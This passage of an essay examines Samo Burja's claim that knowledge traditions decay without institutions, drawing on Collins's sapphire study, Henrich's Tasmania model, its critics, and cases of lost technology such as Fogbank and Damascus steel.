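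If students never learn the generating principles, they may look competent until something is lost or somebody asks a new question. In the imaginary school with the damaged formula, the students would all have given the same answers with the same confidence. Burja thinks such a tradition will eventually die, because no generation passes on everything perfectly and these students can't replace what is lost. The argument is sound if errors accumulate faster than outsiders or lucky rediscoveries can repair them.

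Burja considers syncretism, the mixing of different schools, only a moderately bad sign. It indicates a dead tradition if people import ideas that make no sense in the system, if they import ideas because the original no longer makes sense to them, or if others have captured the institution that carried the tradition. He mentions the blending of Shinto and Buddhism in Japan without saying whether it meets any of these conditions, and he accepts that each case must be judged separately. The Neoplatonists who wrote commentaries on Aristotle also mixed schools, but they helped keep the study of his works going.

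People can also change their tradition a great deal while trying to keep it separate from others. One LessWrong commenter had read that Indonesian pagans, after meeting Christianity and Islam, remodelled their religion along similar lines so that it would count as a "serious religion" and remain distinct. Someone looking for borrowed doctrines could easily miss this kind of change.

### Can anyone spot a counterfeit without a master?

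If only masters can recognise understanding, an outsider looking for a master to ask can't tell one from a skilled impostor. Apprentices are in an even worse position. Polanyi says, in a passage reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, that apprentices pick up hidden rules, including ones the master doesn't know, only by imitating the master uncritically. An apprentice who imitates a bad master this way will pick up bad habits just as faithfully.

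Collins's sapphire study describes people who had to make such a judgement. A Moscow team had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire crystals have a quality factor of up to 400 million, a measure of how long they keep vibrating once set in motion. Nobody in the West could measure a value close to that. In 1998 members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian scientist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow team became convinced that the Russians were right.

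The Glasgow scientists' leader said that Checkhov would suggest a small change and the results would improve, or he would say that a change would make things worse, and it did. The group couldn't yet make the measurement themselves, but they could see whether his predictions came true. They still trusted him after they had failed for three weeks with a crystal he had left them and he wrote to say that it wasn't as good as he had thought. During a further visit in June 1999, they finally measured a value above 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurements at Stanford without any Russians present.

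So people who haven't mastered a skill can sometimes recognise someone who has, if they know enough to follow the work and can see the results. The Glasgow team also took a risk, because an impostor might have blamed the crystal too, and Collins points out that cheating would have been easy. Honest error was unlikely because the crystal could lose energy unnoticed in many ways but could hardly gain any, so mistakes tended to produce low readings.

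The method breaks down when nobody agrees on what a good result looks like. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Scientists who disagree about whether an effect exists also disagree about whether a competent experiment would find it, so they can't use finding it as proof of competence. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between this idea and Collins's realism about tacit knowledge. The laser and sapphire studies assume that some people really have a skill and others don't, but the regress makes it doubtful that anyone can establish this independently of the dispute.

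Still, recognition can't always depend on an existing master, or nobody would ever have recognised a founder. The inventors of the TEA laser went ahead despite written and verbal assurances that the principle couldn't work, and a journal rejected their first article because a referee found it not particularly interesting. But the laser worked, and other laboratories came to learn from them. A meditation teacher has nothing comparable to show a sceptic, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether the teacher's understanding is real.

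## Whether knowledge needs institutions to survive

Even a tradition with good masters and teachers has to replace them every generation, and Burja doesn't expect this to happen by itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Traditions of knowledge normally decay.
2. A tradition therefore lasts only if people deliberately preserve it.
3. Preserving it for generations takes the coordinated work of many people.
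4. Work of that kind needs an institution to maintain and repair it.
5. A lasting tradition therefore needs an institution.

How much this proves depends on what counts as an institution. Burja defines the word so broadly that it covers even a family workshop with settled habits of training apprentices. His conclusion is then hard to deny, but it gives the researcher in his opening problem little to act on. He seems to mean a narrower kind of institution, with a founder, a plan for succession and defences against outsiders, which makes the claim more interesting and easier to challenge.

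Burja's example of a long-lived institution is Kongō Gumi, an Osaka building firm that adopted sons-in-law as apprentices and heirs. He calls it a family-owned company that has operated continuously since 578. The founding date comes from the firm's own tradition, and the family ownership ended in 2006, twelve years before the essay appeared. That year the firm, deep in debt after investing in property, went into liquidation, and the larger builder Takamatsu took over its business. Kongō Gumi still builds temples as a Takamatsu subsidiary.

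It would still be remarkable if one family ran Kongō Gumi for some fourteen centuries. Adoption probably helped, since it lets a family choose an able heir, but many other Japanese family firms that adopted heirs no longer exist. Kongō Gumi also had an unusually good customer in the Shitennō-ji temple, which had to be rebuilt after several fires. The firm's finances eventually failed while its carpentry was still sound, and the skill survived inside another company after the family business ended.

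### Single points of failure and capture

Institutions bring their own dangers. Burja warns that if one organisation does all the teaching, a single teacher with bad judgement can damage the thinking of a whole class. He considers having several centres that work independently and check one another. If each centre has a 20% chance of failing in a given century and the failures are independent, three centres will all fail in the same century only 0.8% of the time. But if a war or a change of fashion destroys all three in one century out of twenty, the risk is at least 5%, however well run each centre is.

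Burja sees further drawbacks to having separate centres. Coordinating them is itself a skill that somebody has to teach, and they are more likely to split into rival schools. They also have to stay in contact to catch each other's mistakes, but this contact also lets mistakes spread.

Redundancy also uses up people who could have learned something else. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* (Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza, 2023) models the opposite arrangement, a population divided into guilds that share no knowledge. People in the model invent tools at a fixed rate, and a guild is more likely to lose a tool if it has few members or already has a lot to remember. A population of 800 had about 2,500 tools on average, whether it was undivided or split into ten guilds. When the population fluctuated between 600 and 1,000, the total ranged from 2,140 to 2,850 tools in the undivided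 group and from 1,520 to 3,580 across the ten guilds. A single guild of ten people had at most 12 tools and at one point lost them all.

Specialisation lets a large society know more but leaves each piece of knowledge with fewer people. Burja's redundant centres would have the opposite effect, as the same number of people would know less in total but be less likely to lose what they knew. The exact figures depend on the model's settings, though Ben-Oren and colleagues found the same pattern with other values.

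Success puts an institution at risk of capture, because power and prestige attract people who want to use it for something other than the tradition. Burja thinks political theory is especially vulnerable because every social theory is also an ideology. This is plausible, but he gives no historical example of a school that collapsed this way.

One of Burja's defences is to understand the tradition, because outsiders can't then distort it unnoticed. This defence weakens as understanding declines, which is when people need it most. Another is to tie money to the tradition, for instance with a grant for people who work only on certain texts. Burja notes that this can backfire if students would learn more from a different book, since nobody will pay them to read it. A donor can also check more easily whether scholars are working on the right texts than whether they understand them, so the grant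 may keep supporting a dead tradition. But if the restrictions are too loose, the institution may still be captured. Burja doesn't say how a founder could find the right balance.

### Practice, competition and revival

One LessWrong commenter argued that farmers keep a tradition alive without anyone setting out to preserve it, because a farmer who has learned a technique badly gets a poor crop. Farming also involves many separate techniques, which gives farmers many chances to notice a mistake. The commenter made the same argument about fighting. Some traditional martial arts are said to have died because their students only rehearse set forms, whereas judo, Brazilian jiu-jitsu and boxing stay alive because people spar and compete.

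If this is right, people can preserve knowledge as a by-product of trying to eat or to win, and the second premise fails. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, a review, offers some support for this. It notes that traits tied to the physical environment, such as technology, change more slowly than traits tied to social structure. This may be because mistakes with technology affect survival directly. But slow change is only indirect evidence of understanding.

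Burja could answer that he already lists checks against reality among the things a living tradition must pass on. He could also add that combat sports have many institutions. Judo has a founder, Kanō Jigorō, who opened its first school in 1882, and a federation that writes its rules. Those rules determine which skills competitors practise. After the federation began restricting leg grabs in 2010, competitors had less reason to learn them, even if they might be useful in a real fight.

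Farming is the better counterexample, but a harvest tests only the methods that year's weather requires. If a severe drought comes every fifty years, a farmer who learned the drought methods wrongly may never find out. Something similar happened with scurvy. According to *Technically Lost*, an essay on how societies forget inventions, a cure based on vitamin C dates from 1747, and the Royal Navy had adopted it by 1799. In 1860 the navy replaced lemon juice with an ineffective substitute, and the knowledge was recovered only in the early 1900s. Faster steamships probably hid the mistake, because crews reached fresh food before they fell ill. The navy was a large institution with every reason to care about scurvy, but its voyages no longer tested whether its remedy worked.

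Another commenter thought it was fine for useless traditions to lose out to competitors, since other traditions take over the useful parts. The commenter is questioning whether preservation is always worth the effort, which it often isn't, rather than disputing Burja's premises. But a tradition can also lose because it has no patrons, and its rivals can take over the useful parts only if someone still understands them.

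Revival raises a harder problem, because it suggests that a tradition can recover after its line of teachers is broken. Today's students of historical European martial arts have no unbroken line of teachers going back to the fifteenth century. They started from surviving manuals, trained with the weapons and, as one commenter put it, made fighting with them a living art again. Another commenter thought curiosity was enough to restore a tradition from a book, as Renaissance scholars did. A third added that people who revive a tradition can avoid flaws that its original followers were stuck with.

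Burja could reply that somebody had to preserve the manuals, and that sparring can show whether a technique works but not whether a fifteenth-century master would have recognised it. Blunt swords and padding also let fencers take risks that would be foolish with sharp swords. So revival is better evidence that a dead tradition can become productive again than that people can recover it faithfully. A researcher planning a long programme therefore has reason to leave detailed instructions and ways of testing them, in case the institution fails.

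### Is decay really the default?

Burja asserts his first premise without evidence, but anthropologists have studied something close to it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of how a population gains or loses a skill. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. But the results also vary, by an amount β, so a lucky or inventive learner occasionally does better than the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

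Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, since the best of a large group is likely to be further above average, and the next generation copies that person. Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners needed to keep the skill at the same level:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* illustrates this with an easier skill, for which α/β is 7, and a harder one, for which it is 9. The formula gives thresholds of about 616 and 4,550 learners. With β set to 1, a population of 5,000 improves at both skills. In a population of 800, the easier skill still improves by about 0.26 per generation, but the harder one declines by about 1.7. On this account, difficult skills decay by default in small groups, while easier skills tend to improve in large ones.

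The model contains no institutions, but it suggests how they might help. Better teaching would lower α, and 800 learners could maintain the harder skill if α fell from 9 to about 7.3. An institution could also put more learners in touch with the best practitioner. But a school that makes everyone learn in the same way may also reduce β, which does harm in this model unless copying becomes more accurate too. For the easier skill, cutting β from 1 to 0.8 without reducing α would raise the threshold from 616 learners to about 3,500.

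Henrich designed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich calculated that Tasmania's estimated population of 4,000 included 800 to 1,000 potential learners of a given skill. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, but fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model if they were easier to make.

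Henrich argues against the idea that the Tasmanians simply stopped making things they didn't need. He compares them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate and also hunted seals and birds, but had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* notes that these groups were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and traded ideas with people to the north. The comparison makes climate an unlikely explanation, but it can't separate the effect of population size from the effect of contact.

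Some of the Tasmanian evidence is disputed. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and most archaeologists take this to mean that people stopped fishing. But the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never developed fishing.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected to Henrich's assumption that all learners can find and copy the most skilled person on the island. Henrich (2006) replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* that this assumption works against his own argument, because skills would decline even faster if learners copied less skilled people. In a rejoinder, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read maintained that such models contradict the data on hunter-gatherers. Vaesen (2012) tried other assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*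 and found that Henrich's model largely held up.

But a few years later, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected it in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They pointed out that population size makes no consistent difference if people copy the majority or their own parents, and that parents do most of the teaching in many small societies. They added that people can make up for a shortage of talent by practising more. A group whose nets catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 may also keep using nets.

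This criticism weakens Henrich's explanation more than Burja's premise. If everyone copies a parent instead of the best practitioner, the ln N term drops out of Henrich's equation, and average skill falls by α − 0.577β every generation, whatever the population size. Since families do keep skills going for centuries, practice must make up much of the loss, as Vaesen and colleagues suggest. Skills may decay because people stop practising them, which is close to what the commenter said about farming.

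The evidence on population size is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex ones, though better tools may also have allowed those groups to grow. In a paper-plane experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes improved over the generations when participants could learn from one predecessor but not when they had two or four, possibly because they had too much to remember. Such a short experiment can't settle what happens over thousands of years, but it shows that having more people to learn from doesn't automatically help.

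Contact between groups may matter as much as population size. In the simulations in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, sparse populations kept useful practices as long as they adopted ideas from distant groups at least as fast as they lost their own. Ordinary travel and exchange would then preserve knowledge without an organisation dedicated to the purpose.

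### Lost technology and lost understanding

In *We rarely lose technology*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois finds that few of the usual examples of lost technology hold up. If knowledge decayed by default everywhere, we should see many real losses. Some of the examples, such as Archimedes's heat ray, almost certainly never worked. Others, such as Inca stonecutting, took great skill but no secret method. Roman concrete owed much of its durability to volcanic ash, which builders still sometimes use. Fortier-Dubois accepts a few real losses, including the exact recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon. The Byzantines kept it so secret that perhaps nobody knew the whole process.

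He thinks people rarely lose technology, because they write it down or can take apart surviving examples, and that when they do lose it, they usually didn't care about it. He makes an exception for small, isolated cultures such as Tasmania, but then says that the Tasmanians, too, lost boomerangs because they no longer cared about them. His only evidence that they stopped caring is the loss itself. His explanation resembles Burja's example of a country that forgets how to make swords and then says it prefers spears.

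*Technically Lost* agrees that permanent losses are rare but separates several things that people can lose: the objects, the memory that they existed, the design, the knowledge of what they were for, and the ability to produce them. Engineers who returned to the F-1 engine of the Saturn V moon rocket in 2013 had surviving engines and all the original design documents. They still had to re-engineer much of the engine, because workers had built each one by hand, with quirks that nobody wrote down. When the US government decided in 1996 to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it found that it no longer knew how to make a classified material called Fogbank. Most of the people who had made it had left, and few records remained.

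Both cases suggest that belonging to a powerful institution is not enough to keep knowledge alive. They also help reconcile Fortier-Dubois with Henrich. Modern civilisation is enormous, but only a few people may know how to make a particular warhead material, so the pool of learners is tiny. Even so, a large civilisation has the money and general expertise to work the method out again.

Conversely, people can understand a technology but be unable to reproduce it. Metallurgists now understand the chemistry of Damascus steel fairly well. Fortier-Dubois says they can make its equivalent, while *Technically Lost* says they still can't reproduce the original reliably, partly because the ores with the right impurities ran out. In Burja's terms, the smiths' tradition died, even though outsiders now know more about the steel than the smiths did.

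The rarity of lost technology is weak evidence that understanding usually survives. A society can replace Greek fire with napalm without recovering anything the Byzantines knew. Some inventions also vanished without a record, so every list of lost technologies is too short by an unknown amount.

Technology is also the easiest kind of knowledge to recover, because an engineer can test whether a rebuilt engine runs. Perhaps 98 or 99% of ancient Greek and Roman literature has disappeared, according to *Technically Lost*, and the missing works include Aristotle's dialogues. A philosopher could write a new dialogue in his style, but no test would show whether Aristotle would have agreed with it.
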